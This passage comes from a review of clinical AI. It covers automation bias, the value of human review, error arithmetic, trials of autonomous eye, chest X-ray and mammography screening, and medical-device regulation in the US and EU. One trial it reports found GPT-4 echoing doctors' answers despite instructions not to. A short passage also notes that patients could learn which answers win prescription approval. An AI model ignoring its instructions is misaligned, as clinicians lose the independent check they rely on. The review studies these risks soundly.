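A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Between the first and last phases, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% to 27.2% among experienced endoscopists and from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

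These results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. If so, the Norwegian result is reassuring about permanent damage but less so about a hospital that uses AI every day and expects its staff to catch the errors. The software also hadn't raised detection among the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss either, since the uncertainty range for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Among the inexperienced, more than a year of ordinary learning between the first and last phases could have hidden a decline.

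### When clinicians and AI do better together

The strongest evidence in favour of clinicians working with AI comes from real patients, in the Swedish MASAI trial. It randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. No more cancers appeared between screening rounds than with standard reading, which suggests that radiologists with AI weren't finding extra harmless cancers while missing more of the dangerous ones. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

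The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study are compatible. If the software misses few cancers, it can improve radiologists' overall results while making them worse at finding the cancers it misses. Most trials measure only how well the clinician and AI perform together, and good results on that measure are not evidence that the clinician is catching the AI's errors. A hospital that wants to count on review as a safeguard needs that evidence.

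Three randomised trials of written cases compare clinicians alone, clinicians with AI and the AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians ordinary reference material, with or without GPT-4. Everett and colleagues used the same cases with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and discuss disagreements. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases with suggestions from GPT-5. Scores can be compared within each row, but those in the third row cannot be compared with those in the first two, because the kidney trial counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

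| Trial | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The AI alone had the highest score in each trial, although in Everett's the difference from doctors with AI was not statistically significant. On cases like these, average accuracy gives little reason to add a reviewer. However, the facts in every case had already been collected and organized. A reviewer who examines a patient may find facts the AI was not given, and these trials could not measure that. AI also helped doctors who had to conduct the consultation themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, their adjusted accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, though the patients were simulated.

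AI support has worked more reliably in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez offers a plausible but untested explanation. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it again, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one. That makes it tempting to accept or dismiss the diagnosis without checking it.

### What makes review more effective

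A common recommendation is that clinicians form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection available against anchoring, or sticking too closely to the first answer one sees. In the kidney trial, participants in the AI group had to answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestions. Of 178 wrong first answers where the AI was right, they corrected 85. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. That is encouraging, but the 69 appear to include cases where the AI agreed, so participants who received bad advice probably switched to a wrong answer at a higher rate.

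In the kidney results, participants in the AI group got only 25% of cases right on their first answers, compared with 37% in the group that never had AI. This may be because people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, though the trial didn't test this. If so, requiring a first opinion would not guarantee that it is independent.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI in this trial was usually right, so an order that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The result may therefore not count against having doctors answer first. A fair test of review would include a known number of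 AI errors and measure how many errors doctors catch in each order.

The trial also found anchoring in the other direction. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have echoed the doctors despite instructions not to. A safer design would have the doctor and the AI each record an answer before either sees the other's.

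Showing the AI's uncertainty also seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating and colour came from averaging the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other models to spot than errors that language models tend to share, so the traffic light could work less well in practice.

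None of these trials varied how many cases a clinician had to review, so the evidence that caseloads need to be manageable is indirect. In the trials where doctors working with AI did better on written cases, they had minutes for each one, and the same benefits may not appear when they have only 12 seconds per case.

### When an assistive system decides in practice

Suppose a hospital buys an assistive system for reading scans and gives its radiologists enough time to examine each one. A year later it triples the caseload, and the radiologists begin to approve almost all of the system's output without checking it. The software, its label, its instructions and its AMA category have not changed, but the software now makes most of the decisions. The degree of autonomy therefore depends on working arrangements as well as the product, and a vendor cannot set it at the time of sale.

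One way to find out who is deciding is to ask what would happen to the patient if the software had given a different output in an otherwise identical case. A clinician who would usually have noticed that the output conflicted with the other evidence has some real control, but if the decision would simply have changed with the output, the software is deciding. By this standard, the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had unintentionally handed over many of their ratings to the software. High agreement alone doesn't show that the software is deciding, because a careful clinician will also agree with accurate software.

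Sánchez observes that a clinician can meet a requirement for a human in the loop by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The Clinician's Veto* that if doctors give only nominal approval to prescriptions, the AI acts and the clinician is liable. Hardian Health adds that manufacturers often don't specify whether clinicians should rely on the output or evaluate the case independently first. The consultancy has a commercial interest here, since it advises companies that want to sell more autonomous products, but the vagueness it describes is a real problem because clinicians can't review a case properly without knowing which of these they are expected to do.

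### Whether weak review is better than none

Nominal or hurried review still catches some serious errors, which is a reason not to dismiss it. In the eye-tracking study, the median reader with AI support found 39% of the cancers that the software had missed; without a reader, all of them would have gone undetected. Some errors also take very little time to notice. One doctor in Everett's trial pointed out that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. A hurried pharmacist might also catch a dose that is ten times too high.

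Weak review can also do harm. Reviewers sometimes make things worse. In Everett's trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors consulted the AI. More importantly, a signature can hide who made the decision. Managers may see a doctor's name on every case and conclude that they don't need to test the software further or limit its scope. After an accident, the person who signed may be blamed. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

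The objection is a good reason to keep an imperfect reviewer, but not to treat that reviewer as a complete safeguard. If a hospital's own tests show that its readers catch 39% of the software's misses, the hospital should keep the readers and plan for the 61% they don't catch.

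## How risk changes when no one reviews each decision

A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors can still leave patients worse off by also overturning correct outputs. Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer does each.

### Errors with and without a reviewer

Suppose a system makes N decisions, and a share e of them are wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share o of the correct ones. The number of errors that reach patients is then:

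N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o]

When a reviewer checks each decision, the total number of errors is the system's errors that the reviewer misses plus the errors that the reviewer introduces. With no reviewer, the share of errors caught (c) and the rate of introduced errors (o) are both zero, so the total is N × e, the number of decisions multiplied by the system's error rate.

If a system makes 100,000 decisions and is wrong 2% of the time, 2,000 errors reach patients without review. A reviewer who catches 60% of those errors stops 1,200 and misses 800. If the reviewer also overturns 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, that adds 980 errors, for a total of 1,780, which is only 220 fewer than without review. If the reviewer overturns 2% of the correct outputs, the total rises to 2,760, and patients would have done better without review. The errors added equal the errors caught when the reviewer overturns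 about 1.2% of correct outputs.

The break-even point falls as the system improves. With the same reviewer, it is 6.7% for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.3% for one that is wrong 0.5% of the time. A reviewer who helped with an early version of the software could therefore do harm with a better one while working in the same way. Automation bias could make this worse by lowering c as people come to trust the software.

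All of this counts every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose most of the system's errors are missed cancers, while most mistaken overrides lead only to an unnecessary second scan. If a system error does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the results look quite different:

| | System errors that reach patients | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors | Harm, with system errors counted five times |
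|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Review, o = 1% | 800 | 980 | 1,780 | 4,980 |
| Review, o = 2% | 800 | 1,960 | 2,760 | 5,960 |

Review now helps in both cases, and the break-even point rises to about 6%. If mistaken overrides were instead more harmful by the same factor, for example because the reviewer often cancelled correct cancer warnings, the break-even point would drop to about 0.25%.

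A single catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose the 2,000 system errors are 1,600 false alarms and 400 missed diseases. A reviewer who catches 70% of the false alarms and 20% of the missed diseases catches 60% of the errors overall, but 320 of the 400 missed diseases get through. The mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study showed a similar pattern.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, and two systems with the same average can carry very different risks. If errors occur independently, 100,000 decisions with a 2% error rate produce 2,000 errors on average with a standard deviation of about 44, so the total will almost always fall between 1,900 and 2,100. But when many hospitals use the same software, a weakness in it produces the same mistake wherever a similar case comes up. If the errors in any two decisions have a correlation ρ, the variance of the total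 is Ne(1 − e)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 44 to about 1,400. The expected total is still 2,000, but a year with 4,000 errors would no longer be surprising.

Clinicians also make correlated errors, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, but one radiologist's bad habit usually affects one hospital. Having different people review the outputs at each site should make errors less correlated, unless the reviewers all defer to the software.

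Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. If clinics photograph 5,000 of 100,000 patients with a camera that the software handles badly, and 20% of those 5,000 get a wrong result, that group has 1,000 errors. If the error rate among the other 95,000 patients is about 1%, the overall rate is still only about 2%.

The error rate can also change over time. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that performance can drift when the patients, scanners or diagnostic criteria change. A vendor's update can change it suddenly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography model. The newer version gave its highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers found between screening rounds, the share did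 not improve (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A clinic that sends only top-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist would benefit from this update, though mainly for cancers that screening was already finding. It would also have to recheck whether 10 was the right threshold.

Without reviewers, a hospital may take longer to discover that something has gone wrong. Suppose the system makes its 100,000 decisions over a year, or about 274 a day, and an update doubles its error rate to 4%. That adds five or six wrong outputs a day. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would go from correcting about three a day to more than six, which the hospital should notice if it tracks corrections. If nobody reviews the outputs and the hospital audits one in 20, it would expect to find about eight errors a month before the update and twice that after it. The auditors might need a month or two to be confident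 that the rate had risen. By then, patients would have received between 160 and 330 additional wrong results.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a general tradeoff in autonomous eye screening, which gains speed and access but loses continual feedback from clinicians. Radiology departments have a similar problem. They rely partly on discrepancy audits, in which radiologists look for mistakes in earlier reports. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits stop working when radiologists no longer take part in reporting. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. They doubt incident reports would be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

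Some patients will also differ from those in the trials. An almost identical version of the retinal camera's software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in primary care. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter comparison and partly to photographs taken by clinic staff instead of experienced photographers. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) likewise names missing and poor-quality images as a common problem outside controlled studies. In an earlier study of young people, cited in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), the camera's sensitivity was about the same as in adults, but its specificity was only 79%, so the rate of false alarms was roughly twice as high.

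People may deceive a system. Someone who wants a prescription could learn which answers lead to approval, or upload a photograph of another person's pill bottle. If the software responds the same way every time, they could pass the method to others. A doctor might become suspicious on hearing the same story three times in a week. Accuracy trials provide little information about this risk because their participants have no reason to cheat.

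Finally, the formula does not count missed incidental findings, such as the possible signs of glaucoma in the pivotal retinal trial. In the same trial, the camera flagged only 13 of the 26 patients who had deposits under the retina or a loss of pigment cells behind it, both possible signs of macular degeneration. Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal.

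All these omissions make autonomy look safer than it is, but the formula also leaves out autonomy's main benefits. It covers only patients who receive a decision, so it leaves out people who would go unexamined without an autonomous system. It does not include delay, although an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. It also does not include consistency. Sánchez notes that a fixed model gives the same output for the same input, while clinicians become less vigilant when they are tired or busy. A consistent error is easier to reproduce and correct than an occasional lapse, though it may affect many more patients before it is corrected.

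### Autonomous eye screening

Retinal screening has the best evidence on autonomous diagnosis, and its pivotal trial is a good example of what an accuracy study can establish. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A reading centre checked the camera's results against wider photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. The camera exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

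Most of the disease the software missed was relatively mild. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients in whom graders found sight-threatening disease from photographs alone, and 47 of 51 when the graders also used the scans. But these figures exclude 33 patients whose photographs the software rejected as too poor to read, and 10 of those patients had disease. Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than diagnosing from it, but only if the clinic then sends the patient to a specialist. The trial also did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight.

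Larger studies have found similar accuracy. In a Thai national programme, an AI system assessed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. It performed comparably to retina specialists.

Wolf's trial, ACCESS, instead measured whether patients had their eyes examined at all. The researchers randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre. One group had an autonomous AI examination during their visit, while the other received the usual education about eye disease and referral to an eye care provider. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. The 100% figure is less remarkable because the patients were already in the clinic, but that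 convenience is much of the technology's appeal.

Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the referral group. The 64% is a share of the 25 people who had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the 22% is a share of everyone in the referral group. Eye care providers saw nearly the same number of patients from each group, 16 from the AI group and 18 from the referral group. None of the 18 had diabetic eye disease, but judging by a retina specialist's review of the AI group's photographs, about 10 of the 25 flagged patients did.

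Attendance can matter a lot, as a rough calculation shows. If 100 young people have diabetic eye disease, a camera with 86% sensitivity would flag 86 of them, and about 55 would see a specialist if 64% followed up. With ordinary referral, at most 22 would. This assumes that people with disease attend at the same rates as participants in the ACCESS trial, but the gap is large enough that the camera could miss many more cases and still get more people to a specialist. The trial was small, some participants already knew the technology from an earlier study, and it did not follow patients' vision.

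A trial in Rwanda provides better evidence on the effect of speed, because AI had screened the patients in both groups. It randomised 275 patients whom the AI had marked for referral. One group received the referral advice immediately, and the other received it after a human had graded their photographs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of the first group attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the second. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

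*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could help a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh see more people. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI examination on all 105 clinic days in the trial. On 51 days, chosen at random, patients whom the AI cleared could leave without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, specialists saw everyone as usual. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour on the days when cleared patients could leave and 1.14 on the other days, an increase of 40%.

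The specialists worked no faster. On both kinds of day they saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour, and the entire gain came from 331 patients who were sent home based on the AI's result alone. That gain is progress only if few of the 331 had disease. Human graders put the AI's sensitivity at 93.9% and its specificity at 84.0%, which implies that about five of them had disease that needed a referral. The clinic gained room for hundreds of other patients but did not schedule more eye treatments per day, so the trial is evidence of higher throughput, not better health. It also involved only three specialists in one health system, and both this paper and the ACCESS paper have an author from the AI's vendor.

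### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The main evidence on automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays concerns accuracy and potential labour savings. Developers can make missed abnormalities rare by setting the software to label an X-ray normal only at very high confidence. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity for abnormal X-rays exceeded 99% at such settings, but specificity fell to between 28% and 67%, leaving radiologists to read between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays.

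AI that identifies normal X-rays saves radiologists only a modest amount of work in hospitals where most X-rays are abnormal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a multicentre study, found that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays at an acceptable threshold. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so this would reduce the number that radiologists report by about 15%. Preventive screening offers more scope because only 1% to 20% of X-rays there are abnormal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

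The mix of patients also affects how reliable an automatic report is. Suppose the software has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Among 1,000 hospital X-rays, of which 710 are abnormal, it would correctly report 145 as normal and wrongly clear about seven abnormal ones, so nearly 5% of its unreviewed reports would be wrong. In a screening programme where only 50 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, it would issue about 475 reports, of which only about one in 950 would be wrong. The software would therefore be safer in the screening programme and save more work there. Some of the missed abnormalities would be minor, and the multicentre study found that the AI remained very sensitive to urgent and critical findings.

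There is no agreed definition of a "normal" X-ray. An old scar on the lung may be unremarkable in an elderly patient but worth investigating in a young one. One study cited by Nash and colleagues separated X-rays with no abnormality from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings. A vendor that counts the unremarkable X-rays as normal can advertise larger savings without changing the software's ability to detect disease.

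Autonomous reporting could also affect the X-rays that radiologists still read. Removing the easy cases would make each radiologist's list more tiring, and Nash and colleagues worry that people who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in recognising one. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in, which would reduce the saving but could also serve as the random audit.

### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

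The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence, although the AI it tested was not fully autonomous. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the readers. Mammograms with the highest score went to two radiologists, as is standard, and the rest went to one. Reading work fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had a single reader. The software's score alone determined whether a mammogram got a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every one.

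Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These measure harm better than agreement with an expert panel does, because they include cancers that screening failed to catch in time. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

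The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met this test fairly narrowly. The AI method may have prevented some interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

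Other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity was statistically significantly higher with AI (80.5% vs 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 vs 89) or larger than the earliest stage (38 vs 48), though the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

MASAI is good evidence for replacing the second reader on lower-risk mammograms, but much weaker evidence for removing the remaining one, because a radiologist read every woman's mammogram in the trial. The researchers also tested the sorting and the on-screen marks together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. If the marks helped the remaining radiologist find cancers, the sorting might perform worse alone. The trial did not measure deaths or, as Sánchez notes, overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused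 harm.

### Prescribing with a physician veto

There is far less evidence on AI prescribing than on AI image reading. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, a 2025 study of the daGOAT model at a blood disease hospital in China. The model predicts severe acute graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant donor attack the recipient's body. It tracks more than 140 clinical measurements after the transplant.

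The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* lists 115 participants. Patients whom a model rated as high risk were to receive 5 mg of ruxolitinib, a drug that suppresses the immune system, twice a day. Those at moderate risk were to receive half that dose, and those at low risk only the usual preventive treatment. Treatment was to last at least 60 days after the transplant, with a lower dose or a pause if a patient's blood counts fell too far.

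Physicians and patients could change or refuse the model's prescriptions. Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, write in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (2026) that most physicians and patients let the AI prescribe. This is evidence that the method was acceptable, but it does not establish that the veto made it safer. A low refusal rate is as ambiguous here as a low override rate is elsewhere. To estimate the formula's c and o, someone would have to determine which prescriptions were wrong and how often physicians changed the wrong ones and the correct ones.

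Unlike most studies of autonomous AI, this one set out to measure a patient outcome, namely whether treatment prevented severe disease and was safe. But it had no control group, and everyone involved knew which treatment patients were getting. Even if very few participants developed severe disease, the reason might be ruxolitinib and not the software's choice of patients. A fair test would compare the software with transplant doctors choosing whom to treat with the same drug.

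The trial's use of "autonomous" is also debatable. Chen and Gale call the model autonomous, but later in the same article they assume that AI is a co-pilot whose recommendations physicians must approve. If physicians had to approve every prescription, the model would be assistive.

Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a larger phase 3 trial with a target of 438 participants and a start date of June 2026. The trial will test preventive ruxolitinib in adults whom the daGOAT model rates at intermediate to high risk. A good result would show that the drug helps these patients, but a doctor might have selected most of them too.

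## How device regulation weighs autonomy against severity

Before a company can sell a medical device, a regulator has to decide how much evidence to demand. For clinical AI, that decision could depend on the system's autonomy, the harm a wrong output could do, or both. Festor and colleagues point out that risk tends to rise with autonomy but depends heavily on the task, since software that mows a lawn badly does much less damage than software that lets a car drift out of its lane. Regulators have combined the two factors in different ways, so a product that faces strict requirements in one place may face almost none in another.

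### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, set out a widely used scheme in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It has two axes. One is the significance of the software's information to a medical decision:

- Software that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action.
- Software that "drives clinical management" helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or finds early signs of disease, and so guides the next step.
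- Software that "informs clinical management" triggers no immediate or near-term action.

The other axis is the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition progresses moderately and is often curable. A non-serious one changes slowly and needs only minor treatment. Together, the axes give four categories, of which IV has the highest impact:

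| Role of the software | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |

In IMDRF's skin cancer examples, the software's role affects its category. Software used to diagnose whether a lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses is in category III.

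Significance is related to autonomy but distinct from it. Software that distinguishes two kinds of stroke on a brain scan is in category IV even if a radiologist checks every result. The absence of a qualified reviewer can raise the severity rating, because IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support.

Epic's sepsis alert would be in category III because it looks for early signs of a critical illness. The retinal camera would also be in category III if diabetic eye disease counts as serious, or in category IV if the risk of blindness makes it critical. Doctronic is harder to place because its list covers many conditions, but IMDRF assigns such software to the highest category that applies. A few medicines, such as blood thinners, could therefore put the whole service in category IV once doctors stop reviewing renewals.

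IMDRF returned to autonomy in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the matrix. The document distinguishes non-autonomous, supervised, conditionally autonomous and autonomous outputs. Its example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician, as ChestLink does. But IMDRF did not say how much a higher degree of autonomy should raise a product's category. It considered rigid universal categories not always possible or useful.

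### Europe's Rule 11

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Separate provisions cover some monitoring software, and everything else is in class I. Vendors can certify most class I software themselves, but from class IIa upwards an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess it.

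Rule 11 does not mention autonomy. Read literally, it would put an advisory sepsis alert in class III, since a wrong decision about sepsis can kill. Official European guidance softens this by using the international matrix, with category IV corresponding to class III, category III to class IIb, and the rest to class IIa. A product that helps a clinician diagnose a critical illness can therefore be one class lower than one that makes the diagnosis.

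Two skin cancer products fit this pattern. DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps clinicians decide whether a lesion needs a referral or biopsy, received a class IIb certificate, according to Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device*. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can rule out cancer without a clinician's review and is in class III.

ChestLink fits this pattern less well. It also clears patients without clinician review, and a chest X-ray can reveal lung cancer, but Hardian Health lists it as class IIb, perhaps because its maker describes it as a tool for identifying normal X-rays, whereas DERM's maker claims that DERM detects cancer. If so, the maker's description affected the class independently of autonomy and severity.

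### The American exemption for decision support

American law starts from a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
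2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes the retinal camera, ChestLink and DERM, no matter how carefully a clinician checks their results. It also separates products that seem similar. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the series is a device.

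Under the third condition, software that advises patients or their carers can't use the exemption. Doctronic would have trouble qualifying once it sends renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's review, because no health professional would receive a recommendation to consider.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition can determine whether a program is regulated as a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the studies, supplies the full reports and shows which ones best match the patient, so it is exempt. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device. A vendor can therefore avoid regulation by disclosing more, which is a useful incentive. However, the distinction does not take into account how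 dangerous the drugs are.

Severity matters mainly as a limit on the exemption, which does not cover software that meets the criteria for the FDA's highest-risk class of device. The government can also withdraw the exemption from a particular function, after notice and a comment period, if that function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

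The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions Congress had not written (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

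The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one option. A single answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules.

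The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The agency no longer actively regulates programs that estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from accepted information such as blood pressure and smoking history. It still oversees programs that predict such an event within the next 24 hours.

The 2022 version also stated, under the third condition, that exempt software must not support time-critical decisions. The FDA deleted that sentence, and many readers concluded that urgent uses could now qualify. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this a mistake, because the FDA moved the limit to the fourth condition. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that urgency still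 counts, because a clinician in a hurry has too little time to examine the basis of a recommendation.

The FDA still does not define "time-critical". Its examples include a sepsis alarm, which it regards as a device and which closely resembles Epic's alert. They also include software that uses daily readings to predict hospitalisation for heart failure, although the FDA gives no time frame for that prediction. The FDA does not treat a one-year estimate of the risk of death after a lung transplant as time-critical.

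The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth condition too. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. Better evidence now exists, but it doesn't fit the FDA's line between urgent and non-urgent decisions very well, since flawed advice misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan even though they weren't rushed. Urgency probably makes automation bias worse, but clinicians can also miss errors when they have time.

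### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies alongside its device rules. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most medical AI from class IIa upwards. Article 14 then requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. It combines autonomy and severity more explicitly than Rule 11 does.

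Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* describes the duties of vendors and deployers. The vendor must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it and intervene, which may require a way to override an output. Article 14 also requires the vendor to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

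The Act does not require a clinician to approve every output. An autonomous system could comply if trained staff monitored its performance and could stop it. It is less clear how much monitoring would be enough for a system like ChestLink, where clinicians audit only a sample.

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would have taken AI medical devices mostly out of the Act. The device rules have no human oversight requirement of their own, so for several months it was unclear whether these devices would still be subject to one.

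On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a separate package of AI Act amendments. Industry associations had lobbied for a single route to approval, and Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with far fewer direct obligations. The negotiators rejected that move in the final agreement, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, but they did move machinery to that part of the Act.

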